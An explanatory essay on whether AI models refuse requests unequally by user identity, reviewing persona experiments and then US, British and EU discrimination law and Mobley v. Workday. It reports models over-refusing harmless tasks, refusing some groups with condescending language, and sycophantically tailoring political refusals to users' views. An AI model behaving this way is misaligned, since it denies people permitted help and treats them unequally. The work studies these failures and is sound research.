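A lender can list its model's variables and test the effect of each one. An assistant in an ordinary conversation has no fixed list of inputs, because it takes in whatever the user types, along with the earlier conversation, her saved memories and the developer's instructions. Her grammar is part of what she types, so it can't be removed the way a lender can drop a variable.

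An assistant has no single score for refusal, whereas a lender can set a cutoff on an applicant's predicted chance of default. The assistant produces a probability for each possible next word, picks one and repeats, so a refusal is a long series of small choices. Running a message many times can give an estimate of how often the assistant refuses it, but that estimate applies only to that message in that context, and rewording the question may change it. A credit model usually gives the same applicant the same score every time, regardless of how she phrases her application.

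Deleting statements such as "I am Black" from profiles and memories leaves implied cues such as dialect, which can affect a model's responses on their own. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback had led models to describe African Americans favorably but left their judgments of African American English as negative as before. Deletion could also increase stereotyping, because in a 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models generally relied less on stereotypes when users had said who they were.

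A developer could go further and rewrite every message in standard English before it reaches the model, but that risks changing its meaning. In African American English, "I be taking two" means the speaker usually takes two. A careless rewrite would turn it into "I am taking two", which describes what she is doing tonight. If she is asking about sleeping pills, the answer should depend on which she meant.

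## What experiments have found about refusals and user identity

Most of the evidence on unequal refusals comes from experiments with invented users. Researchers add a short biography, or a sentence such as "I'm Muslim", to a request and check whether the model refuses it more often than the same request from someone else. The results vary widely, depending largely on which model the researchers tested and which users they compared. One model refused some users about three times as often as an anonymous user, while others treated every group almost alike across thousands of replies.

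### The first experiments

For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. They had the model write five short self-introductions for each kind of user, including conservatives and liberals, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age groups, and fans of every National Football League (NFL) team. Each conversation opened with one of these introductions, followed by a request for either forbidden information or a left-wing or right-wing policy or argument. GPT-4o judged whether each reply did what the user wanted, so a polite change of subject counted as a refusal.

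Users' political views had a large effect on how often GPT-3.5 refused political requests. It refused right-wing requests 44% of the time when they came from conservatives and 76% of the time when they came from liberals. For left-wing requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with what the user seems to believe. Users' political views made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for forbidden information.

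Title VII does not protect political opinion, but GPT-3.5 seemed to infer it from traits that Title VII does protect. To measure this, the researchers compared patterns of refusal. Let $r_q$ be the list of refusal rates for persona $q$, with one entry per request, and let $\bar r_{\text{con}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{lib}}$ be the average lists for conservative and liberal personas. A group's "guardrail conservatism" is

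$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\rho(r_q,\bar r_{\text{con}})-\rho(r_q,\bar r_{\text{lib}})\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation coefficient and the average runs over the group's personas. A higher score means that the model's refusals follow the conservative pattern more closely. Scores rose with age. Among the ethnic groups, White personas scored as the most conservative and Black personas as the most liberal. Football fans' scores rose with the share of Republicans in their team's real fan base (correlation 0.42). This reverses the usual direction of proxy discrimination, because race seems to have stood in for politics.

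GPT-3.5 also refused requests for forbidden information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups. These results are much less reliable than the political ones. When the researchers compared two sets of Black personas, and two sets of White personas, they found significant differences between sets of the same race on forbidden information but not on political requests. With five introductions per group, an apparent effect of race could come from something else in the text. For example, the Asian American and Latino personas consistently named the country their family had come from, but the Black and White ones did not always mention ancestry abroad.

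Li and colleagues kept only requests that ChatGPT refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial personas. This is a sensible way to find an effect, but it selects the requests on which a small influence matters most, so the overall refusal rates do not show how often ChatGPT refused ordinary users.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.61% of the questions when it was given no information about the user, but almost 11% when a biography described the user as a foreigner with little education who was not a native English speaker. The other two models did not refuse these users more often. GPT-4's rate fell from 0.19% to 0.03% and Llama 3's from 1.95% to 1.83%.

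When the researchers read Claude's refusals, they found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. In one, Claude declined a question because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A court would find that refusal hard to excuse as a safety measure, since it had nothing to do with danger. Claude also declined questions about nuclear power, anatomy and women's health from less educated Iranian or Russian users.

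The 11% figure combines nationality, schooling and English proficiency, so it cannot show which of them mattered. That is a problem for a legal argument, because discrimination law protects national origin but not lack of education. The accuracy results suggest that nationality mattered less by itself, because the models' accuracy varied much less by country when the user was well educated. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also warn that many of the biographies were caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the results.

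### When the model plays the persona

A biography describes the user to the model, whereas a persona instruction often asks the model to imitate someone. For example, a researcher might ask a model to rate a text's offensiveness as a Muslim person would. If the model refuses, it may be declining to impersonate a Muslim rather than refusing to help one. Persona experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how models treat their users.

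In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with downloadable weights, giving them 15 personas that specified a gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to judge how offensive or how polite a text was, or whether one sentence logically followed from another. On average, they refused 14.68% of the offensiveness tasks, 5.64% of the politeness tasks and 1.37% of the logic tasks. None of these tasks is dangerous, so all of the refusals were false refusals.

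Black personas drew the most refusals, averaging 14.67%, followed by White personas at 12.34%. The rate was about 8% for transgender and Muslim personas and about 4% for male and able-bodied personas. Bias against minorities alone does not explain the high rate for White personas. One possible explanation is that both "Black" and "White" are common in the racist requests that safety training teaches models to refuse, but nobody has tested this.

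The researchers also estimated how much each experimental choice mattered. For a factor $X$, such as the persona or the model, their measure is essentially the average distance between the refusal rate for each value of $X$ and the overall rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\left|P(\text{refusal}\mid X)-P(\text{refusal})\right|$$

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. They conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

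That conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the ranking depends on which models the study included. Two of the 16 were Llama 2 models, which refused between 77% and 87% of the offensiveness tasks, so the choice of model was bound to look important. Averaging across models can also hide large effects. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of prompts that let it answer freely and almost none that told it to reply only with a label. Llama 2 7B refused 60.92% of the free-answer prompts and about 84% of the label-only ones. These effects partly cancel out in the average, so the wording looks unimportant even though it strongly affected both models. Averaging could hide the effect of a particular persona on a particular model in the same way.

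### Stated identity, dialect and the effect of any biography

Haq and Saldías call their result a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect bypasses safeguards that a stated identity triggers. Their counts support a narrower conclusion. Qwen 3 VL 8B never refused, so the finding depends entirely on Gemma 3 12B. Each version of the user sent Gemma about 2,200 prompts. The counts below cover Gemma's evasive replies but not its 38 explicit refusals. The figure for White and Singaporean users is the total minus the other counts.

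| What the model saw | Evasive replies | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 28% |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| Instruction in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English | 16 | 1% |

Prompts in African American English drew fewer evasions than prompts that stated an identity, but raised the evasion rate by about one percentage point compared with plain standard English. Much of the apparent penalty for being Black came from including any biography, since even the White and Singaporean versions drew more than four times as many evasions as no biography.

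Haq and Saldías still found a racial gap, estimating that the model refused the Black user 7.5 percentage points more often than the White user. The two biographies differed by a single word, so this is cleaner evidence of a racial effect than Li and colleagues' comparison of whole introductions. But explicit refusals were few, and the White user received the most, 15 of 38.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether an assistant would refuse the woman with the sleeping pills. Only the instruction was in dialect, and the model had to continue text from Wikipedia, which is unlike answering a question about a dose.

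Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, separated the effect of including a user biography from the effect of disclosing a mental health condition in it. He tested eight models as agents, using software tools to complete tasks with several steps. Each of the 176 tasks had a harmful and a harmless version. In the first condition, the user gave no personal information. In the second, he said he was a project coordinator who liked reading, films and occasional travel. In the third, he added, "I have a mental health condition." The table gives the share of tasks that six of the models refused at any point.

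| Model | Tasks | No biography | Ordinary biography | Mental health condition added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harmless | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT 5.2 | Harmful | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Harmful | 35.2% | 38.1% | 43.2% |

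Claude Opus 4.5 refused 49 harmless tasks from the anonymous user, 67 from the project coordinator, and 81 from the project coordinator who disclosed a mental health condition. More than half of the increase came from adding a few bland sentences about work and hobbies. A researcher who compared only the anonymous user with the user who disclosed a mental health condition would have attributed the whole increase to the disclosure.

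The disclosure still added 14 refusals of harmless tasks. Yildirim calls its effects modest and notes that not all remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test on three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the models may have reacted to mental health in particular. Yildirim does not conclude that stigma is responsible. A model might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a safety filter might react to the keywords, or the extra text might distract the model from the task.

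Counting refusals also understates the harm to these users. GPT 5.2's average score for completing the harmless tasks fell from 62.3% with no biography to 55.7% with the ordinary one and 51.9% with the disclosure. A user who gets a worse result from an agent may not realize anything went wrong, whereas a user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Requests for help with crimes

Refusing a harmful request is usually right, so a group that receives fewer refusals is not necessarily better off. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts or with excuses for them. They tested ten models, but only three with stated user identities.

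In the American scenarios, GPT-4o and o3-mini helped users of color more often than White users. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 to 5.4 for o3-mini. In the Chinese scenarios, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant difference between Han and minority users, but both helped elderly users more often than young adults, by roughly four to seven points. Differences between men and women were not significant in either country. The models also gave more help to users with no religion and to those in less prestigious jobs.

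Wang and colleagues see this as a harm to the groups that received more help, because bad advice can lead them into legal trouble. That is plausible for someone who doesn't realize that what she is asking about is a crime. But the same reply would help a determined criminal and harm his victim. White users faced more refusals in this experiment, whereas Asian Americans faced the most in the GPT-3.5 experiment. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and requests were different, but together they rule out a general claim that AI assistants refuse minorities more.

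### Experiments that found little or no difference

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest of these tests, which found that stated identity had almost no effect on refusals. The researchers took 654 Reddit posts by people with suicidal thoughts and 500 social media posts about self-harm. They tested each post in its original form and in 15 versions that began with a sentence such as "I'm gay" or "I'm White". These versions covered nine marginalized identities, four majority identities, students and teachers. Including runs with a second system prompt and some less serious posts, six models produced about 250,000 replies. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage, only referred the writer elsewhere or offered only generic reassurance.

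Average refusal rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one case. On the Reddit posts, the largest gap was in Phi-4-mini, which refused marginalized users less often than majority users (16.5% and 18.2%). The gap was less than half a percentage point in the other five models. Goel and colleagues' figures show that disclosing a marginalized identity slightly increased refusals in two models, though they write that it did not increase them in any model. The larger increase was from 2.5% to 2.9%, in GPT-4o-mini.

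An average over nine identities could still hide a problem for one of them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.4% of the Reddit posts from Muslims and 9.8% of those from Christians, and a lawyer with a Muslim client would start with that comparison. But the gap may not mean much, because the same model refused White users 17.6% of the time and some replies treated "I'm Christian" as a person's name. A few gaps of this size could also occur by chance with so many identities and models.

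The model's instructions affected refusals much more than the user's identity did. When Goel and colleagues replaced a simple request for empathy with detailed guidelines written with a clinician, Llama's average refusal rate for marginalized users fell from 13.5% to 0.3%, and Phi-4-mini's fell from 16.5% to 5.9%. A business that offers one of these models to people in distress could therefore prevent many refusals without retraining the model.

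Even when refusal rates were equal, replies differed by user identity in ways that an audit counting only refusals would have missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed immigrants' distress to their being immigrants in 14% of its replies to the Reddit posts and 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts, although the original posts never mentioned immigration. In one pair of replies, the one to the White user mentioned "financial worries" where the one to the immigrant mentioned "your immigration status". No model did this in more than 1.1% of its replies to majority users.

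*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found no refusals in 450 replies from ChatGPT 5.3. The study used three versions of 50 real questions from a counseling website, in which the writer identified as straight, identified as LGBTQIA+ or did not say. Each version was run three times. The questions concerned depression, anxiety, self-esteem and breakups, so there was little reason to refuse anyone.

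Zero refusals in 150 replies to LGBTQIA+ users do not prove that the true rate is zero. If the replies are independent and the refusal rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{150}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{150}=0.05,\quad\text{so } p\approx 2\%$$

The experiment rules out refusal rates well above 2%, but not smaller ones. The actual upper limit is higher because the replies came from only 50 questions. The result is still useful evidence against a large effect in ordinary counseling conversations.

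Callihoo and colleagues also found that the content of replies changed with the user's identity. ChatGPT mentioned that identity in response to 39 of the 50 questions from LGBTQIA+ users, but only two of the 50 from straight users. In reply to a question about hearing voices, it discussed bisexuality with a woman who had said nothing about her sexuality. The researchers treat this as a striking error by the model, but information from another test may have leaked in. They opened a new chat for every question, which does not clear ChatGPT's saved memories.

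In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether claiming to be an expert changes how cautious a model is. They asked five open models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The user was anonymous or claimed to be a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. The team had predicted that users who claimed expertise would get fewer warnings, but those users did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models trust people who claim a profession, because Sadi and colleagues counted warnings, not refusals, and asked only questions that models should answer for anyone. A claimed profession is more likely to matter for a request such as the maximum dose of a dangerous drug.

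In a separate set of medical questions, stating any identity made the answers about 45% longer. Answers to patients and physicians therefore both differed from answers to an anonymous user, as did answers to users with any biography in Haq and Saldías's experiment. So comparing two stated identities is a better test of discrimination than comparing one identity with none.

### Newer models and what remains untested

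Gaps in refusal rates between identities have shrunk in some model families, mainly because the models now refuse less. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' offensiveness task, the refusal rate fell from 87.36% in Llama 2 13B to 0.10% in Llama 3.2 3B. If all 15 personas are equally common, no persona's rate can be above 1.5% in the newer model, so the gap between any two is at most 1.5 percentage points. The relative difference could remain, however. A model that cuts its refusal rates for two groups from 10% and 5% to 1% and 0.5% still refuses the first group twice as often.

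The trend is not universal. Qwen models fell from 17.27% in Qwen 1.5 32B to zero in Qwen 2.5 32B, and later Qwen models hardly refused anyone in the experiments by Haq and Saldías and by Goel and colleagues. But Gemma models rose from 0.19% in Gemma 7B to 13.18% in Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma 3 12B evaded many of the Black user's prompts. Claude Opus 4.5, which was newer than any of these Gemma models, refused nearly half of the harmless agent tasks from a user with a mental health condition. A new release can therefore make refusals less equal, and results for one developer's models don't reliably predict results for another's.

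Very little of this research covers the most capable systems, and none of it covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Yildirim tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the only sensitive traits he varied were mental health and, on three models, physical disability and chronic illness. Callihoo and colleagues tested a ChatGPT model from 2026 but varied only sexual orientation and gender identity. Across all of this research, only one commercial model from 2026 was tested with a stated race. It was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lighter model, and the test used only posts about distress and suicide.

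There is even less evidence on implied cues. Only Haq and Saldías measured how African American English affects refusals, and they used two small open models. None of the researchers in these experiments sent a commercial assistant the same medical or legal questions in two dialects. The researchers also put the user's identity right next to the request, whereas a real user might reveal it gradually or have mentioned it months earlier. When Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used real conversations to study advice, differences between groups nearly disappeared. Differences in refusals might do the same, but someone would have to test this on real conversations.

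## Which laws reach a chatbot's refusal and who would be liable

The woman who asked about sleeping pills needs a law that covers her before a court can consider whether her dialect is a proxy or whether the refusal was justified. Most discrimination statutes govern particular kinds of decision, such as hiring an applicant or approving a mortgage. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) points out that American and European law are both organized this way, and that much of what a generative model produces is not such a decision. Title VII applies when an employer has a model choose whom to interview, as it would to any other selection method, but a model that won't tell someone the maximum dose of a pill isn't deciding whether they get a job, a loan or a home.

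That leaves laws on contracts, health care and services offered to the public. The table shows their likely reach. Most entries are inferences from the wording of the laws and from rulings on other businesses.

| Law | Who has to comply | Covers a general chatbot? | Covers unintended racial effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II of the Civil Rights Act (US) | Hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment | Probably not | Unsettled |
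| Section 1981 (US) | Anyone who makes contracts | Yes, if the user has a contract | No |
| Unruh Act (California) | Business establishments | Yes | No |
| Law Against Discrimination (New Jersey) | Public accommodations, among others | Perhaps | Yes |
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (US) | Health programs with federal funding | Only as part of such a program | Disputed |
| Equality Act (Britain) | Anyone who serves the public | Yes | Yes |
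| Racial Equality Directive (EU) | Suppliers of goods and services to the public | Probably | Yes |

### American laws on services and contracts

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial and religious discrimination in a limited list of public accommodations, which leaves out most shops. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained that AOL had let other users abuse Islam in its chat rooms. A federal judge in Virginia held that Title II covers only physical places, so it did not apply to the chat rooms. A user who argued that a chatbot is a place of entertainment would meet the same objection. Even if she won, she could get an injunction but not damages under Title II.

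Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It doesn't require a physical place, and since 1991 it has also covered the benefits of a contract. A user who pays for an assistant has a contract, and a user who accepts the terms of a free service probably does too. But a user who sues has to prove intentional discrimination. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that race must also be a but-for cause, so she would have to show that she would have received an answer if she had not been Black.

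But-for causation is unusually easy to study in a model, because a tester can send the same request again with one cue changed. It is still hard to prove for one user, since the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose the assistant refuses a share $p_d$ of requests in dialect and $p_s$ of the same requests in standard English, and that writing in dialect never turns a refusal into an answer. The share of refusals to dialect speakers that the dialect caused is then

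$$\frac{p_d-p_s}{p_d}$$

This is more than half only if $p_d$ is more than twice $p_s$. Some courts reason similarly when a plaintiff blames a chemical for a disease that also has other causes. If $p_d$ is 10% and $p_s$ is 2%, the dialect caused 80% of the refusals, so it probably caused hers. By the same formula, the dialect would account for only about 18% of Gemma's evasive replies to African American English in Haq and Saldías's experiment. A user who had stated her race could test the effect of race directly, but the dialect speaker would also have to connect the dialect to race.

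California's Unruh Act is broader than Title II. It requires equal services "in all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and courts apply it to online companies. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a state appeals court let a man sue the dating app for charging higher prices for its premium service to users over 30. The Act lists primary language as well as race, so a speaker of African American English could avoid having to argue that dialect is a proxy for race if a court accepted it as her primary language. Each violation carries at least $4,000 in damages. Proving intent is again the obstacle, because the California Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), a case about a landlord's minimum income rule, that the Act does not cover disparate impact.

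*Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) suggests a way around that obstacle. The plaintiff complained that Facebook's advertising tools kept insurance ads from women and older people. A California appeals court let her claim proceed because the tools used age and gender explicitly. By analogy, an assistant that refuses more often when a user says she is Black might be using race explicitly. The developer would reply that nobody chose race as a criterion for the assistant, whereas Facebook's engineers built age and gender into their product. The analogy is weaker when the assistant responds to a user's dialect, because dialect only implies race.

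A user would have a better chance in New Jersey because its Law Against Discrimination covers disparate impact in public accommodations, which state rules confirmed in December 2025. The user would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a public accommodation. In *Dale v. Boy Scouts of America* (1999), the state's supreme court held that a public accommodation need not have a fixed location. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, but on First Amendment grounds.

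### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Equality Act covers anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", so it can apply to a free chatbot. It treats providing a service of lower quality than usual as a failure to provide it, which would help a user who received only a partial answer. The Act also prohibits indirect discrimination. Once the user proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the company has to disprove it, which may be difficult if the company cannot explain its own model.

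The Act has drawbacks for her. A court that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards damages. Parliament also did not define how far these provisions apply abroad, so a user in Leeds who sues a developer in San Francisco may first have to argue that the Act applies.

In the EU, the Racial Equality Directive, the law at issue in *CHEZ*, covers access to services available to the public. A 2004 directive does the same for sex but exempts media content, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's answers fall under that exemption. No EU directive covers religion, age, disability or sexual orientation outside employment. A Muslim user who is refused more often would therefore depend on national law unless she could show a link to ethnic origin.

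### Laws written for AI

Laws on AI are mostly divided by sector in the same way. Colorado's 2024 AI Act originally required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. A deployer is a business that offers or uses a model in its own operations. The Act covered systems that help make "consequential decisions" about education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, legal services or essential government services. It excluded chatbots that answer questions under a policy against harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in such a decision. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026 while it debated changes.

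Texas's law, which took effect in January 2026, has no such division. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A developer whose model picked up a dialect gap in training faces little legal risk under it.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness, screens job applicants or triages emergency patients. Providers of these systems must check their training data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone asks it about pills. If the underlying model is powerful enough to pose what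 the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has separate duties, including testing the model. A user who is refused can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives her no right to compensation.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on whether a software company is liable for discrimination by tools its customers use. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, which employers use to collect and screen applications, and he alleges that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, which suggests no person read it. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

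Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she found that it did not show that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. Mobley added facts and filed again.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Title VII and the federal age and disability statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday handle a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. It made no difference that software did this. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet maker is not an agent, because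 its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin supported this with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination.

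Lin also let the disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as a specific employment practice, even though employers configured the tools differently. She found that the tools could plausibly have detected Mobley's race and age, because his résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college.

Mobley lost his claims of intentional discrimination, including the one under section 1981. He argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but Lin followed earlier rulings that knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed him to ask to revive the claims if he found evidence of intent. His claim that Workday had aided discrimination by employers also failed, partly because he had not alleged that Workday knew the employers were breaking the law.

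In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a collective, by opting in to a single case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as one policy that affected them all. Whether that system has a disparate impact by age can therefore be decided once for the whole group, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its scores. The standard at that stage was low, and the order allowed Workday to challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered more evidence.

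On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs some of that evidence by refusing to make Workday hand over data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned the tests, so a company can advertise its tests and keep the results secret. The judge did order Workday to produce demographic records on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself and the records could show what it knew about disparities.

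The plaintiffs also wanted data on everyone who had applied to Workday's customers. The magistrate judge found that they had not shown that Workday controlled the data. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court added in July that Workday did not possess the data either. The data is stored on Workday's servers, but in customer accounts that Workday cannot freely open under its contracts.

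*Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, from Mealey's, reported in March 2026 that Lin had let disparate impact claims proceed but told the plaintiffs to improve some of their California and disability claims. On June 22 she allowed the California employment claims. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the ruling means Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. The plaintiffs had also alleged that hiring tools can treat medical leave and signs of treatment as proxies for illness. Lin allowed those allegations because they fell within the changes she had permitted, so the ruling does not endorse a test for proxies. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal over whether job applicants can bring disparate impact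 claims under the age statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective. Workday asked the court to break it up, and opposed a class action over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the available data did not include it. Workday adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from employers that never turned on the disputed features. This comparison could damage the plaintiffs' case, though it relies on applicants' own accounts rather than measured rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

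Private suits like this one matter more now that federal agencies have withdrawn from enforcing disparate impact law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) calls that law one of the few legal incentives to ensure that automated hiring tools work as advertised.

### Developer, deployer or vendor

When a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, it is the only company to sue. Liability is harder to assign when a bank or hospital puts another company's model into its own product. Zollo and colleagues observe that US civil rights law has traditionally focused on the deployer, because it makes the decision, and that recent rulings may extend liability to developers. Swisher cites *Harper v. Sirius XM*, a 2025 complaint in which a job applicant is suing the employer over its use of screening software from another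 company, iCIMS.

A company that deploys a chatbot cannot avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. That case was about negligently giving wrong information, but a court would probably treat a discriminatory refusal on a company's website in the same way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law now bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

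The reasoning in *Mobley* would extend to a developer only if the statute covers agents and the deployer has delegated one of its regulated functions. A bank that lets an assistant answer questions about mortgages has arguably delegated part of a loan officer's job. A company that sells the bank a general model without knowing how the bank will use it is more like a spreadsheet maker.

Strydom reads the rulings as separating what a vendor's AI does from what the customer's settings do. With an assistant, the settings include the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. If a bank instructs the assistant to turn away anyone whose writing seems "unprofessional", the refusals are the bank's act. If the instructions are neutral and the refusals come from training, responsibility shifts toward the developer. A separate safety filter from a third company is more like Workday's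 tools than like the spreadsheet, because it decides which messages get through.

Responsibility is harder to divide between the developer and the business deploying the model for assistants than for hiring software, because instructions and training interact. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, new instructions alone removed nearly all of one model's refusals of marginalized users, so a court might reasonably hold both companies responsible for refusals that come from training. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

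### The likely defenses

A developer would first argue that nobody intended the refusals. That defense would defeat a section 1981 claim and most Unruh Act claims, even with evidence of awareness, as *Mobley* shows. It would fail under British law and New Jersey's rules, which cover unintended effects.

A developer might also argue that there is no identifiable practice to challenge. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that generative AI defeats discrimination law here. A court can strike down a diploma requirement, the paper argues, but a model's bias comes from its entire architecture, and different companies may train, adjust and deploy the model. The paper is right that no single criterion causes the refusals. But Judge Lin accepted Workday's whole set of screening tools as one practice, and the claimants in *Essop* did not have to explain why the test they challenged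 produced a disparity. Workday's tools do have a narrower purpose than a general assistant, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge something specific, such as how the assistant answers questions about medicines, than to challenge the whole model, which covers too much to measure or justify.

Free speech is a more serious defense in the United States. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because that would compel her to express a message she rejected. A developer could argue that an order to answer questions compels its speech too. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is the company's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

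Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the free-speech defense fits rather poorly when a refusal depends on who asks. The designer objected to a message and said she would make other websites for gay clients. The assistant in the sedative case gives the same dosing information to someone who writes in standard English, so the developer doesn't object to the message. The defense is stronger when an assistant refuses a topic for everyone, as the bakers in *Ashers* did.

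Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have used it to dismiss discrimination claims against platforms, including a Title II claim in *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015) over Facebook's decision to block a group's page in India. But an assistant writes its own refusals, unlike Facebook, which blocked a page the group had written. The statute also protects good-faith decisions to restrict access to objectionable material. A developer could invoke that provision, though declining to write an answer is different from blocking existing material.

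Terms of service are more likely to stop a case in practice. Many require users to resolve disputes individually in private arbitration, and few people would do that over one refused question. Courts enforce these terms only if users had fair notice. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI failed to force subscribers to its Grok chatbot into arbitration over automatic renewals because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies, so a state attorney general could still sue. Britain's Equality Act makes contract terms unenforceable if they would exclude the Act's protections. A company could also defend its refusals as a safety measure, but that defense concerns whether the refusals are justified, not whether a law covers them.

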